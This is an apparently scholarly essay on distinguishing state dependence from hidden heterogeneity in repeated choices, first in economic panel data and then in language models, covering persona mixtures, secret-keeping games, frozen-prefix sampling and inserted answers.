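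The data on Heckman's younger women fail this check. Forty-nine of them worked in exactly two of the three years from 1968 to 1970. If each woman had a constant probability of working, about 16 should have followed each of the three possible patterns. Instead, 24 worked in the first two years, 20 in the last two, and only 5 in the first and third. Chance would produce an imbalance this large in only about one in 500 samples. But drifting urns also make neighbouring years alike, so the failure is not evidence of true state dependence. Heckman concluded that drift in the unmeasured influences adequately described these women's work patterns.

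### Comparing AABB with ABAB

If only the last answer affects the next one, a comparison of two sequences can measure the effect without any information about how respondents differ. The method assumes a logit. A respondent with tendency $\alpha$ chooses A with probability

$$b=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}}\ \text{ after a B,}\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\gamma)}}\ \text{ after an A.}$$

The tendency $\alpha$ can vary from respondent to respondent, but $\gamma$ is the same for everyone. The odds of A are $e^\gamma$ times higher after an A than after a B. If $f$ is the chance that the respondent's first recorded answer is A, then

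$$P(AABB)=f\,a\,(1-a)(1-b),\qquad P(ABAB)=f\,(1-a)\,b\,(1-a).$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{P(AABB)}{P(ABAB)}=\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}=e^{\gamma}.$$

Both $\alpha$ and $f$ cancel. Suppose one respondent chooses A with probability 0.25 after a B and 0.5 after an A, and another with probabilities 0.5 and 0.75. For both, AABB is three times as likely as ABAB, so it is also three times as frequent in any population of such respondents. Because $f$ cancels, the initial conditions problem disappears. If $\gamma$ is zero, the two sequences are equally frequent.

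The method needs four answers. AABB and ABAB have the same first answer, the same last answer and the same number of As, and the cancellation depends on all three. With only three answers, the first, the last and the number of As determine the middle one, so no two different sequences match in all these ways.

This comparison goes back to the econometrician Gary Chamberlain, who also gave conditions under which the model is not identified. Honoré and Kyriazidou (2000), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables*, gave stronger conditions for identifying the effect of the last answer when outside influences, such as family income, also affect the choice. *Transition Probabilities and Moment Restrictions in Dynamic Fixed Effects Logit Models* extends the approach to models in which several previous answers matter.

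The test misses the state dependence in Pólya's urn. AABB and ABAB each have probability 1/30, so the estimate of $\gamma$ is zero, even though the chance of a third A after two As is 3/4. The test assumes that only the last draw matters, but the urn's contents depend on all the earlier draws. Drift causes the opposite error. A respondent whose leaning moves from A to B halfway through will often produce AABB and seldom ABAB, so the test will falsely indicate state dependence.

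Browning and Carro (2009), in *Dynamic binary outcome models with maximal heterogeneity*, argue against assuming that everyone has the same $\gamma$. They describe a cautious worker who chooses a safe job and so is less likely than a colleague to become unemployed. If she does lose it, she may be more likely than the colleague to stay unemployed, because she spends longer looking for another safe job. No model with a common $\gamma$ allows both. If $\gamma$ varies, the ratio of AABB to ABAB becomes a weighted average of $e^\gamma$, in which people who tend to repeat themselves can offset people who tend to alternate.

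### Assigning the first answer

An experimenter who can choose the first answer can distinguish Pólya's urn from the uniform mixture. To make the first answer A, she picks the A ball from the urn and returns it with another A ball.

| Chance that the next answer is A | Uniform mixture | Pólya's urn |
|---|---|---|
| After an A that the respondent produced | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| After an A that the experimenter assigned | 1/2 | 2/3 |

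In the mixture, an A that the respondent produced is evidence of a high $p$, which makes another A more likely. An assigned A is not evidence about the respondent, so the chance of another A stays at its average of 1/2. In the urn, the extra ball raises that chance to 2/3 whether the respondent produced the first A or was assigned it. About 90 respondents are enough to tell 1/2 from 2/3 with a 5% risk of error in either direction.

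The same idea works without a precise model of either process. The experimenter assigns A to a random half of the respondents and B to the other half, then compares their next answers. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so any difference in their next answers beyond chance is an effect of the assignment. In the example where everyone disliked repetition, the chance of A would be 35% after an assigned A and 65% after an assigned B. The respondents' different leanings hid this effect in their own pairs of answers.

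The comparison measures the effect of ordinary answers only if an assigned answer affects the respondent the same way a chosen one would. This is true of a ball in an urn, but a person who takes the gamble because they were told to may feel no commitment to gambling afterwards. Economists can also rarely assign people to jobs or unemployment. Inserting an answer into a language model's conversation is much easier, but the model may respond to it differently than to an answer it generated.

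### Respondents who drift

Without assignment, the way correlations fade with distance gives some evidence about drift. Suppose that account M's cautious and bold personas have a 10% chance of replacing each other between one answer and the next. Compare this with fixed personas, Pólya's urn, and a process with no personas in which the chance of an A is 0.68 after an A and 0.32 after a B:

| Correlation between answers | One apart | Two apart | Three apart |
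|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed personas (account M) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Pólya's urn | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Personas that switch 10% of the time | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Only the last answer matters | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

With drifting personas, the correlation is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. Dividing the one-step correlation, 0.288 before rounding, by 0.8 gives 0.36, which is account M's intraclass correlation. When only the last answer matters, the correlation falls much faster, because the two-step correlation is the square of the one-step correlation.

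Heckman used similar evidence to choose between permanent differences and drift. For the older women, he estimated that unmeasured influences on work had a correlation of about 0.92 between consecutive years and 0.85 between years two apart. Permanent differences plus independent yearly fluctuations would make the two correlations equal, while steady drift would make the second about 0.84.

When the persona changes at random and the answers do not affect the changes, the process is a *hidden Markov model*. Allman and colleagues prove that with $r$ personas and two options, $2r-1$ consecutive answers are generically enough to recover each persona's choice probability and the chances of switching between personas. This is the same number as when the persona never changes.

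The proof focuses on the persona behind the middle answer. Given that persona, the earlier answers, the middle answer and the later answers form three groups that are independent of one another. Kruskal's theorem applies because these groups act as three separate measures. Fewer answers are needed when there are more options. For eight personas, 15 consecutive answers are enough with two options, and five are enough with four.

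The result does not cover some special cases, such as when a new persona is chosen at random for each answer, regardless of the previous persona. Successive answers are then independent and show no sign of the personas. The result also assumes that an answer does not affect the next persona, so a good fit to a hidden Markov model is not by itself evidence against state dependence.

### Respondents who differ in how they react

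Browning and Carro's model allows both heterogeneity and state dependence, and lets the strength of state dependence differ between people. Each respondent has one probability of choosing A first, another of choosing A after an A, and a third of choosing A after a B. The effect of the previous answer is the second probability minus the third.

This model is testable. For each respondent, the probability of a sequence depends only on the first answer and on how many times each kind of step occurs, such as A to B or B to B. BBAB and BABB both start with B and contain the same steps in a different order, so they must be equally frequent in any population of such respondents. Seven answers can form 128 sequences, but the model allows at most 44 different probabilities among them.

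Browning and Carro also calculate that three answers can support two classes of respondent, four can support three, and eight can support 14. These figures concern local identification, meaning that no slightly different set of classes fits equally well, though a very different set might. Browning and Carro contrast their conditions with a more general 2009 treatment by Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu, whose main result for this setting requires at least eight periods. Browning and Carro also found large differences in unemployment patterns among Danish workers with very similar recorded characteristics.

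### Bounds instead of a single answer

Researchers who reject all of these models can still narrow the range of possible effects. In *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, Torgovitsky (2019) uses *potential outcomes*, which describe what a person would do next under each possible current state, although only one of those states occurs.

When each respondent chooses A or B twice, every respondent belongs to one of eight types. A type specifies the first answer, the second answer that would follow an A, and the second answer that would follow a B. The observed frequency of each answer pair is the sum of two types' shares. For example, respondents who answer AA include some who would also have chosen A after a B and some who would not. The data and any extra assumptions restrict the eight shares, and a computer can search the remaining possibilities for the smallest and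 largest effect of the first answer on the second. Torgovitsky does this with linear programming, a standard method for problems whose restrictions are all linear.

Account M's pairs (34% AA, 16% AB, 16% BA and 34% BB) show how much the assumptions contribute. The effect of the first answer is the share of respondents who would choose A after an A, minus the share who would choose A after a B.

| Assumptions | Possible effect |
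|---|---|
| None | −0.32 to 0.68 |
| An A never turns a later A into a B | 0 to 0.68 |
| Also, those who chose A first are at least as inclined to choose A next, whichever first answer everyone had | 0 to 0.36 |

Even the narrowest range includes both a pure mixture, in which the first answer has no effect, and a process with no personas, in which the first answer accounts for all of the observed persistence. Getting a lower bound above zero requires more periods or stronger assumptions. Torgovitsky applied his method to US survey data on working-age men with a high-school education and estimated that state dependence accounts for at least 30% to 40% of the persistence in their unemployment over four months. The rest could come from differences between the men or from further state dependence.

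## What stays fixed between two answers of a language model?

Between two surveys, a worker keeps unrecorded skills, habits and memories, but a language model keeps nothing of this kind between two answers. In the formula that Shanahan and colleagues use, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the tokens so far. So two runs with the same weights (the numbers in the network, set during training), the same arithmetic and the same text so far have the same probabilities for everything that follows.

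The network computes a lot that never appears in the text. For each token it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which the software usually saves to avoid repeating the work. The activations may well encode something like a plan or a character. But they depend only on the weights and the text, so if someone deletes them and feeds the same text in again, the network reproduces them. This means they can't encode a cautious character in one run and a bold one in another when the text is identical.

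The two things that can persist between answers are therefore the weights and the text. The weights are the same in every run, so a habit learned in training, such as a general preference for safe options, is present every time. The text can differ from run to run. With fixed weights and arithmetic, accounts D and M can be true only if the runs contain different text before the choice.

Suppose the prompt demands a letter immediately and the experimenter then repeats the question in the same conversation. Across runs, the contexts for the second answer differ only in whether the first letter was A or B. If the two answers agree more often than chance predicts, the first letter must be the reason, which Heckman would call state dependence. The model's second answer has the same probabilities whether the model chose the first letter or the experimenter inserted it, provided the tokens are identical.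 If a model's answers matched Pólya's urn, each answer would be changing the odds of later ones, as draws from the urn do, even though a mixture with a hidden bias fixed at the start would produce the same records.

If the model reasons before choosing, the reasoning can carry differences from the first answer to the second, but only if the software keeps it. Many models write reasoning that users don't see, and *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 documentation for the practice of discarding it between turns. When the reasoning is discarded, cautious reasoning before the first choice can affect the second only through the visible reply. Experimenters need to check what their own service keeps.

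### Twenty questions without an object

Shanahan and colleagues call the set of characters that fit the text so far a *superposition*. They compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, who works out the part while playing it, rather than an actor who has studied a script. A complete run is one path through a branching tree of possible continuations. They take no position on whether the network represents the characters explicitly.

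In the twenty questions example, the model answers without having chosen an object. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the example into a classroom game and compares the model's behavior to a version of twenty questions described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the answers gradually determine the object.

A smaller game shows why this is hard to notice. A person secretly picks a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and a questioner asks about 1, then 2, and so on. A program with no secret number can imitate the person. It answers yes to the first question with probability 1/10. If it answered no, it answers yes to the second with probability 1/9, then to the third with probability 1/8, and so on. If only 10 remains, it always answers yes. After one yes, it answers no to every other number. Each number has a 1/10 chance of getting the yes, just as with the person, so no record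 of complete games can distinguish the two.

The difference appears if the questioner returns to the start of the game before each question, so that no answer can influence another. The person, who still has the same number in mind, says yes to exactly one of the ten questions. The program answers yes to each with probability 1/10, independently, so it gives exactly one yes in 39% of games, none in 35% and two or more in 26%. Shanahan and colleagues' test of regenerating the final reply works for the same reason.

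They also point out that this is easy to fix by having the model write the object down, either in a monologue hidden from the user or in code in the visible conversation. The object is then part of the text, and the model can consult it.

### Asking a model about its secret number

*LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) reports a version of the number game with 17 models. The researchers told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked about each number roughly 200 times, in separate queries, and added up the ten "yes" rates.

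A respondent who had really picked a number and answered truthfully would give a total of 1, even if the number changed from run to run, because the ten rates would be the probabilities of picking each number. Two versions of GPT-4o scored 0. They denied every number every time, which no truthful respondent with a number in mind could do. One possible reason is that any particular number is probably wrong, so a model that always gives the likelier reply will always say no.

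A third version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, which is close to 1 but is weak evidence of a commitment, because a program that answers yes to each number one time in ten also scores 1. The ten rates come from single-shot answers, which can't show whether a yes to 3 goes with a no to 7.

In a second experiment in the same paper, the model had to think of four numbers, duplicate them, and then rearrange and discard numbers until two remained. The procedure guarantees that the last two are equal, whatever the starting numbers. When models answered without writing out any steps, the best of them named two equal numbers in 26% of 150 trials, and most did so in less than 6%. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, succeeded in all 150. The reasoning puts the numbers into the text, where later steps can use them.

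Even a correct pair of answers doesn't prove that a model tracked a number. About two thirds of the correct answers from o1-Mini, another reasoning model, involved the number seven. A strong preference for seven, stored in the weights, would make two answers match fairly often even if no number persisted between them.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's supposed secret choice through a whole conversation. They gave the model a list of ten numbers or ten objects and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then asked it yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked the first model there which item it had chosen, so the question never appeared in the main conversation.

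The named item changed at least once in 94% to 100% of games, depending on the model and the type of list. In the number game, GPT-4o named a new item after 43% of turns, although the model that checked its public answers detected no contradictions in them. Luo and colleagues describe this as drift from an original target. However, they set the temperature to 0 wherever the software allowed, which removes the random draw, so the reply depends only on the conversation. Each turn makes the conversation longer and so changes the input, which can change the reply even if there was never a target.

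Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its side answers close to its first answer reduced the changes from 37% of turns to 14%, but 95% of games still contained at least one change.

### Why a secret has to be written down

Baldelli and colleagues prove that the problem follows from the model having only the public conversation. Suppose the host in a game of Hangman has revealed "c_t" and the player guesses "a". The host must fill the gap if the secret word is *cat* and reject the guess if it is *cot*. The model has the same text in both cases, so its probability of filling the gap is also the same, but correct play requires a probability of 1 for *cat* and 0 for *cot*.

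The argument applies only if the secret varies between games. A model that chose *cat* every time could answer consistently from its weights alone, and a new player couldn't tell that the word never changes. But a model can't choose a different word each time, keep it out of the text and stick to it. The same applies to personas. A persona common to all runs can be in the weights, but one that varies at random between runs can link two answers only after it has affected the text. Saying that the model drew a persona before its first token describes the model's predictions, since there is no stored value that represents the persona.

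To test this, Baldelli and colleagues copied each game into several branches after four turns. In one branch they asked the model for its secret, and in the others they asked about five candidates that fitted the game so far, including the word revealed in the first branch. A model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the rest. With only the public conversation in the context, four open-weight models passed in 2% to 12% of Hangman games. When the researchers also kept the hidden reasoning there, the same models passed in 82% to 98%. Brief private notes that the model rewrote every turn worked about as well.

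Keeping the reasoning was not always enough. In a second task, where the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, keeping it improved Qwen3 32B's result only from 12% to 16%. A secret that differs between games has to be in the text, but the model also has to use it and keep it from the other player.

### Prediction as inference about a hidden character

Many researchers describe a model's behaviour within a context as Bayesian inference. In this view, the text is evidence about a hidden source, such as a type of writer, and each prediction averages over the sources that remain plausible.

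In account M, for example, an A makes the cautious persona more likely and so raises the chance of another A from 0.5 to 0.68. A second A raises it to 0.76, while a B after the first A brings it back to 0.5. A program can recompute this chance from the earlier answers each time without selecting a persona. Its sequences of answers have exactly the same probabilities as those of a respondent whose persona was fixed from the start.

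The reading can be wrong, because a model's predictions need not follow any such rule. De Finetti's theorem implies that if a model's answers are exchangeable and could continue forever, some hidden $p$ describes them. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the *martingale property*. If $X_i$ is the $i$th answer, then for every $k$,

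$$P(X_{n+1}=A \mid X_1,\ldots,X_n)=P(X_{n+k}=A \mid X_1,\ldots,X_n).$$

On average, the model's next answers do not change the probabilities of its later ones. Account M has this property. After one A, the chance that the next answer is A is 0.68. If it is A, the chance of an A on the following answer rises to 0.765; otherwise it falls to 0.5. The average is $0.68 \times 0.765 + 0.32 \times 0.5$, which is again 0.68. The process in which only the last answer matters lacks the property. Its chance of an A is also 0.68 right after an A, but one answer later it falls to $0.68^2 + 0.32^2$, or about 0.56.

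Falck and colleagues gave several models 50 simulated coin tosses with a known bias and had them generate more. They checked whether the average stayed constant and whether two tosses were related in the same way however far apart they were, and compared the results with a Bayesian program's. When generating 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian program, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models left that range more often when they generated 100 tosses. The models did worse on bell-shaped numerical data and simulated patient records, and the researchers concluded that they were not Bayesian.

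The shorter continuations are more relevant to an experimenter who wants two or three answers. Falck and colleagues note that small slips accumulate. A 1% chance of a slip at each step gives a 22% chance of at least one in 25 steps and 63% in 100. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and coin tosses are very different from personas. The quota-filling in *Do Language Models Mix?* is newer evidence against the Bayesian reading, at least when a prompt states the probabilities, because no mixture of fixed choice probabilities can produce it.

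Training can bring a model closer to the Bayesian pattern. Wang and colleagues assumed that the order of a person's earlier answers shouldn't affect predictions of later ones, so they shuffled each person's questions and answers during training. Their model learns to treat those answers as evidence about one respondent who stays the same throughout. An off-the-shelf assistant may not have had this training, and its answers could depend heavily on the order of earlier ones.

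### One persona selected by training

Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained further to become assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes what that further training may do. On this account, a model learns from its initial training text to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, so users are in effect talking to that character. The paper leaves open how complete this account is, and whether anything besides the Assistant also drives the model's behaviour.

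The two descriptions are compatible, since later training could narrow a wide distribution of characters to a small region. If it does, we should expect fewer splits that come from sharply different personas, and account D becomes less plausible for a finished assistant than for a base model. Account U could still be wrong, because the same Assistant could write a cautious argument in one run and a bold one in the next, and then choose accordingly. The choice probability would then vary between contexts, as in account M, even though every run had the same character in the ordinary sense.

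### What else can differ between calls

The argument so far assumes fixed weights and arithmetic. A company that runs a model for the public may change either, and may also add text the experimenter never sees.

| What may differ | Where it is | Same for repeated draws from one saved text? | Same across fresh calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | Text | Yes | No |
| Stored facts about the user | Text added by the service | Yes, if the service adds the same text | Often, within one account |
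| Prompt wording | Text | Yes | Yes, unless the experimenter varies it |
| Model version | Weights | Yes, if the version is fixed | Yes, if the version is fixed |
| Routing between models | Choice of weights | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |
| Small numerical differences | Arithmetic | No | No |

The three versions of GPT-4o had totals of 0, 1.085 and 0 in the number game, which shows how much the version can matter. Wording matters too. *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game* (Hoza, 2025) found that prompt design and the choice of model both affected performance in a similar game. An experimenter can keep version and wording from being hidden variables by requesting a dated version and recording which wording she used. They become hidden if she pools results without keeping track of them.

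Routing can create a hidden variable outside the text. Suppose a service sends half of its users to a version that always picks A and the other half to a version that always picks B. Each user then has a definite value before the first token, and account D is true of the users. Pairs of answers grouped by user would give an intraclass correlation of 1, even if every context were identical. But if the service routes each request separately, two draws from the same saved text reach different versions half the time. The correlation is then 0, even though each version always gives the same answer.

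Numerical differences arise because computers round numbers. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit of the result, and the order may depend on how many other requests a machine is handling. The effect on the probabilities is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can decide which one a model picks at temperature 0. The rounding error doesn't persist from one answer to the next, but a token picked because of it stays in the text, and all the later reasoning may follow from that token.

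Stored facts about the user are easy to overlook because the experimenter didn't write them. If a chat product stores a note that a user dislikes risk and adds it to every new conversation, all of that user's "fresh" calls share text that other users' calls lack.

Whether two calls count as repeated answers therefore depends on which source of variation the experimenter is studying. Fresh calls from one account share the prompt, the stored facts and, if the version is fixed, the weights, but each call samples its own reasoning and any persona that emerges as the model writes. For a study of these personas, a thousand fresh calls with the money-or-gamble prompt are therefore a thousand single-shot answers. A researcher who groups them by account and finds a positive correlation has probably measured the effect of the stored facts or the routing.

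## Which sampling designs identify what in a language model?

An experimenter who asks a language model the money-or-gamble question several times decides what text the answers share. The answers may share the prompt alone, a growing conversation, or a *frozen prefix*, an opening text that the model wrote once and the experimenter reuses to start several independent continuations. The table compares five designs.

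| Design | What stays fixed | Are the answers conditionally independent? | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fresh calls | The prompt | Yes, but each has a new context | The average choice probability | How the variance splits |
| The same question repeated in one conversation | The opening, while the text grows | No | How often answers repeat or change | Whether the opening or the earlier answers are responsible |
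| A questionnaire answered in one text | The opening, while the text grows | No | Which answers occur together | Whether the opening or the earlier answers are responsible, and how random each answer is |
| Independent continuations of a frozen prefix | All the text up to the cut | Yes | Variance between and within openings | How the variance would split at another cut |
| A conversation with an inserted earlier answer | Everything except the inserted answer | Yes, if each comes from a separate branch | The effect of the inserted text | Why it has that effect |

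If the prompt demands the letter immediately, all fresh calls share one context, but a single context gives no differences between contexts to measure.

### Repeating questions in one conversation

If earlier answers had no effect, some conversations would lean towards A and others towards B, but over many conversations A would be as common the thirtieth time a question was asked in the same conversation as in fresh calls. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *B-score* with eight models and 36 questions. They asked each question in 30 fresh calls and then 30 times in one conversation, and repeated the whole procedure to give ten runs.

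When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 in 70% of fresh calls. In a conversation, it chose each of the ten digits about 10% of the time. Across questions asking for a random choice, the share of its most common fresh-call answer fell from 77% in fresh calls to 29% in conversations. For questions about preferences, it fell from 89% to 68%. No mixture of fixed choice probabilities can produce these changes, so the pair formulas would give a misleading intraclass correlation for these conversations.

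The B-score of an answer is its share in fresh calls minus its share when the question is repeated within a conversation. Vo and colleagues read a score of zero as a likely sign of a real preference when the model keeps giving the same answer, as GPT-4o did when it voted for Biden over Trump every time. When answers are less one-sided, a model that chose at random on the first turn and then repeated itself would also average zero over many conversations. A nonzero average is therefore evidence that earlier answers affect later ones, but an average of zero doesn't show that they have no effect.

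Earlier answers can also influence later ones in a questionnaire, where the effect is harder to notice because no question repeats. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations with Llama 3.1. Some received different kinds of answers in different conversations, and this happened more often when a conversation stayed on one topic. Shuffling the questions shows whether their order matters, but earlier answers can still influence later ones. Researchers can remove that influence by asking each question in a separate branch from the same opening.

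### Two hundred openings with five answers each

In the frozen-prefix design, the experimenter makes 200 fresh calls, lets the model reason in each, and stops it before it chooses. She saves the 200 prefixes and samples five choices from each in separate calls, so that no choice is in the context of another.

Repeated continuations from a saved opening must all start from exactly the same tokens. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, so converting tokens to text and back can change the context the model receives. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), which branched from partly finished reasoning, avoided this by restarting from the original token IDs.

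*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts finished reasoning partway through, generates new endings, and groups their answers with the original one. The original answer can replace a new draw only if the position of the cut doesn't depend on how the run ended. The paper cuts after a fixed fraction of the finished text, so the position depends on the run's total length. If long runs tend to end in B, the position of the cut contains information about the original answer that it doesn't contain about the new ones. Cutting after a fixed number of tokens, or at the end of the first paragraph, avoids this problem.

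Suppose the experimenter gets these counts:

| As among five answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | 35 | 38 | 27 | 24 | 43 | 33 |

In total, 501 of the 1,000 answers are A. To estimate the variance within openings, she uses the rate at which two answers from the same opening disagree. That rate is $2p(1-p)$ on average, so an opening with $K$ As among $n$ answers gives the estimate

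$$\frac{K(n-K)}{n(n-1)}.$$

With five answers, this is 0 for openings with zero or five As, 0.2 for those with one or four, and 0.3 for those with two or three. The average is $(81\times0.2+51\times0.3)/200$, or about 0.158.

The variance of the 200 observed shares is 0.125. Some of it is chance, because a share based on five answers varies even when $p$ doesn't. That part is one fifth of the within-opening variance, or 0.032. Subtracting it leaves 0.093 for the variance between openings, so

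$$\hat\rho=\frac{0.093}{0.093+0.158}=0.37.$$

The standard error is about 0.034, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.30 to 0.44. If she calculates the interval by resampling, she should resample whole openings instead of individual answers, because five answers from one opening provide information about only that opening. Five answers per opening are also enough to recover a mixture of up to three classes, by Vandermeulen and Scott's bound.

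A $\rho$ of 0.37 shows that the openings matter, but they may differ only in their arguments about this gamble rather than in something as general as a persona. To find out, she can draw answers to the road question in further branches from the same openings. If the openings that more often lead to the sure money also more often lead to the safe road, they differ in more than their arguments about the gamble.

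### When the software reports probabilities

If the opening ends immediately before the choice and the service reports token probabilities, one request per opening gives $p$ itself. Values from 200 openings are then a direct sample from the mixing distribution, and the limits on what a few answers can reveal no longer apply. With 95% confidence, the estimated share of openings with $p$ below a threshold is within about 10 percentage points of the true share, for all thresholds at once.

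The probabilities must be computed at the same temperature at which the model draws its answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, read the scores of the option letters after the words "My answer is:". They sampled answers at temperature 1 but converted the scores to probabilities at temperature 3.3 for the model Gemma 3 12B, so that its confidence would match its accuracy. This is sensible for measuring confidence but would distort a mixing distribution. An answer that the model gives 98% of the time would appear to have a probability of about 77%.

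The experimenter also has to add up the probabilities of all the ways of writing the same choice, such as "A" and "Option A". If the model would normally write more reasoning after the cut, the next token's probability is not the probability of the choice, so she still has to branch by sampling continuations from the cut.

### The split depends on where the prefix ends

Let $p_t$ be the chance that the model eventually chooses A, given the first $t$ tokens of its reply. Adding a token changes the variance of this chance as follows:

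$$\mathrm{Var}(p_{t+1})=\mathrm{Var}(p_t)+E[\mathrm{Var}(p_{t+1}\mid\text{first }t\text{ tokens})].$$

The last term can't be negative, and the total variance stays at $\mu(1-\mu)$. A longer prefix can therefore only move variance from within openings to between them. Here is a made-up model at four cuts:

| Where the prefix ends | Possible values of $p$ | Variance between | Variance within | $\rho$ |
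|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the prompt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After the first sentence | 0.35 or 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.09 |
| After all the reasoning | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| After the answer | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The same model matches account U when the prefix ends at the first cut, account M at the third and account D at the last. So reporting an intraclass correlation of 0.36 for a model means little unless the researcher also says where the prefix ended.

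The likely final answer can change abruptly partway through a reply. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took single replies from GPT-3.5 and restarted them at each token. They sampled 30 continuations for each likely alternative token. On one question about an actress, the leading answer was Robin Tunney until the 34th token, where the reply named Mia Sara, and nearly all continuations after that gave Mia Sara. The confidence estimated from that reply rose from about 40% at the first token to about 100% at the last. On a maths question, the answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket. They found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the replies to one puzzle about letters, but in none of the replies to a simple coin-flip task.

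Replies also don't settle at a standard point. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the probabilities of possible final answers through the reasoning of sixteen models. It measured how far through the reasoning a single answer reached 80% and stayed above it. The paper's variance figures imply that about 64% of the variation in this point was between replies by the same model on the same set of questions. Cutting replies off halfway through their reasoning would stop some before they had settled and others long afterwards.

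An experimenter interested in a persona that exists before the model discusses the options should cut the reply before that discussion starts. Cutting after "so I'll take the sure money" gives a $\rho$ near 1, but only because the opening already contains the answer. Reporting several cuts is safer. Four cuts, each with 200 openings and five branches per opening, need 4,000 continuations, or 600,000 tokens if the continuations average 150 tokens. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per reply because they restarted at every token.

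### Reused reasoning in a survey about noodles

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated shoppers, came close to this design. It compared several models with 52 respondents to a 2010 Korean survey, who had said which brand of instant noodles they would buy, and how many packs, under 12 promotions.

In some conditions, the model first wrote background assumptions about a respondent, with instructions not to name a brand or quantity. This is a good precaution because it keeps the answer out of the background text. The researchers generated one such text for each respondent in each of five runs and inserted it into the prompts for all 12 promotions. This gave 260 texts and 3,120 responses per model and prompt format.

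However, each text received only one response per promotion. A simulated respondent's five responses to one promotion came from five different texts, so they mix differences between the texts with randomness in the responses to each text. Responses to different promotions can show that the texts differ, but no set of questions can show that a choice is random if each is asked only once.

This affects how we should interpret one of the study's main findings, that models matched human answers less well when they wrote assumptions first. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, was 0.264 without reasoning, 0.286 with free-form reasoning and 0.290 with guided reasoning. Moon and colleagues suggest that the reasoning commits a model to one justification and so narrows its answers. Drawing a second response to each promotion from each existing reasoning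 text would test this. It would require 3,120 short responses per configuration and no new reasoning. The condition without reasoning needs no change, because its five runs already repeat the same prompt.

### Inserting an earlier answer

The experimenter can also write the earlier answer herself, putting A in some copies of the same opening and B in others, and then compare the model's next answers.

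Recording a choice in the text can have a very large effect on later answers. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model had to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Because nothing in the text recorded a choice, its later answers were spread over all ten. When the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, that option received about 99.9% of the answer probability. When the researchers sampled a choice from the model and added it to the history, later answers matched it in about 99% of branches.

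Knowing that an inserted answer has an effect doesn't reveal why. Suppose the choice comes with no reasoning, and an inserted A raises the chance of another A from 0.5 to 0.68. At least three explanations fit:

- The model copies the earlier letter 36% of the time and otherwise picks evenly.
- The model treats the letter as its own commitment and tries to stay consistent with it.
- The model infers who is speaking, which under account M gives exactly 0.68.

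The last explanation is a particular problem for language models. An answer that an experimenter assigns to a person is no evidence about that person, but a model responds to an inserted A exactly as it would to an identical A it had generated. Inserting answers can therefore distinguish Pólya's urn from a mixture of people, but not a model that copies earlier answers from one that infers a persona from them.

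Further conditions can help separate these explanations. If the experimenter swaps the labels, a model that copies letters will repeat the earlier letter, while a model that stays consistent will repeat the earlier choice about the money under its new letter. Attributing the earlier answer to someone else should weaken consistency more than copying. An inferred persona should also affect the road question. Longer histories can help distinguish persona inference from copying. After an inserted A and then a B, the chance of an A is 0.5 if the model is inferring a persona from account M, but 0.32 if it is copying the latest letter. Each check rules out only a simple version of an explanation, and a model may do several of these things at once.

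Another useful comparison is between showing a model its first answer and hiding it. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then let it reconsider, sometimes with advice supposedly from another model. Averaged over the kinds of advice, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when "xx" replaced it. With a visible answer and no advice, it never changed. Repeated answers in one conversation would therefore have agreed perfectly, even on questions where the first answer was close to a guess. In a separate task, the researchers displayed a wrong answer as the model's own. This control is useful because pure copying should reproduce a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

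Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to learn from such shifts in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. They wanted to tell whether a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the text could really continue in several ways. They took a passage whose next word the model was unsure about, put before it a copy that ended with one of the candidate words, and measured how much the model's uncertainty fell. They expected a model to copy the word more readily when it lacked knowledge.

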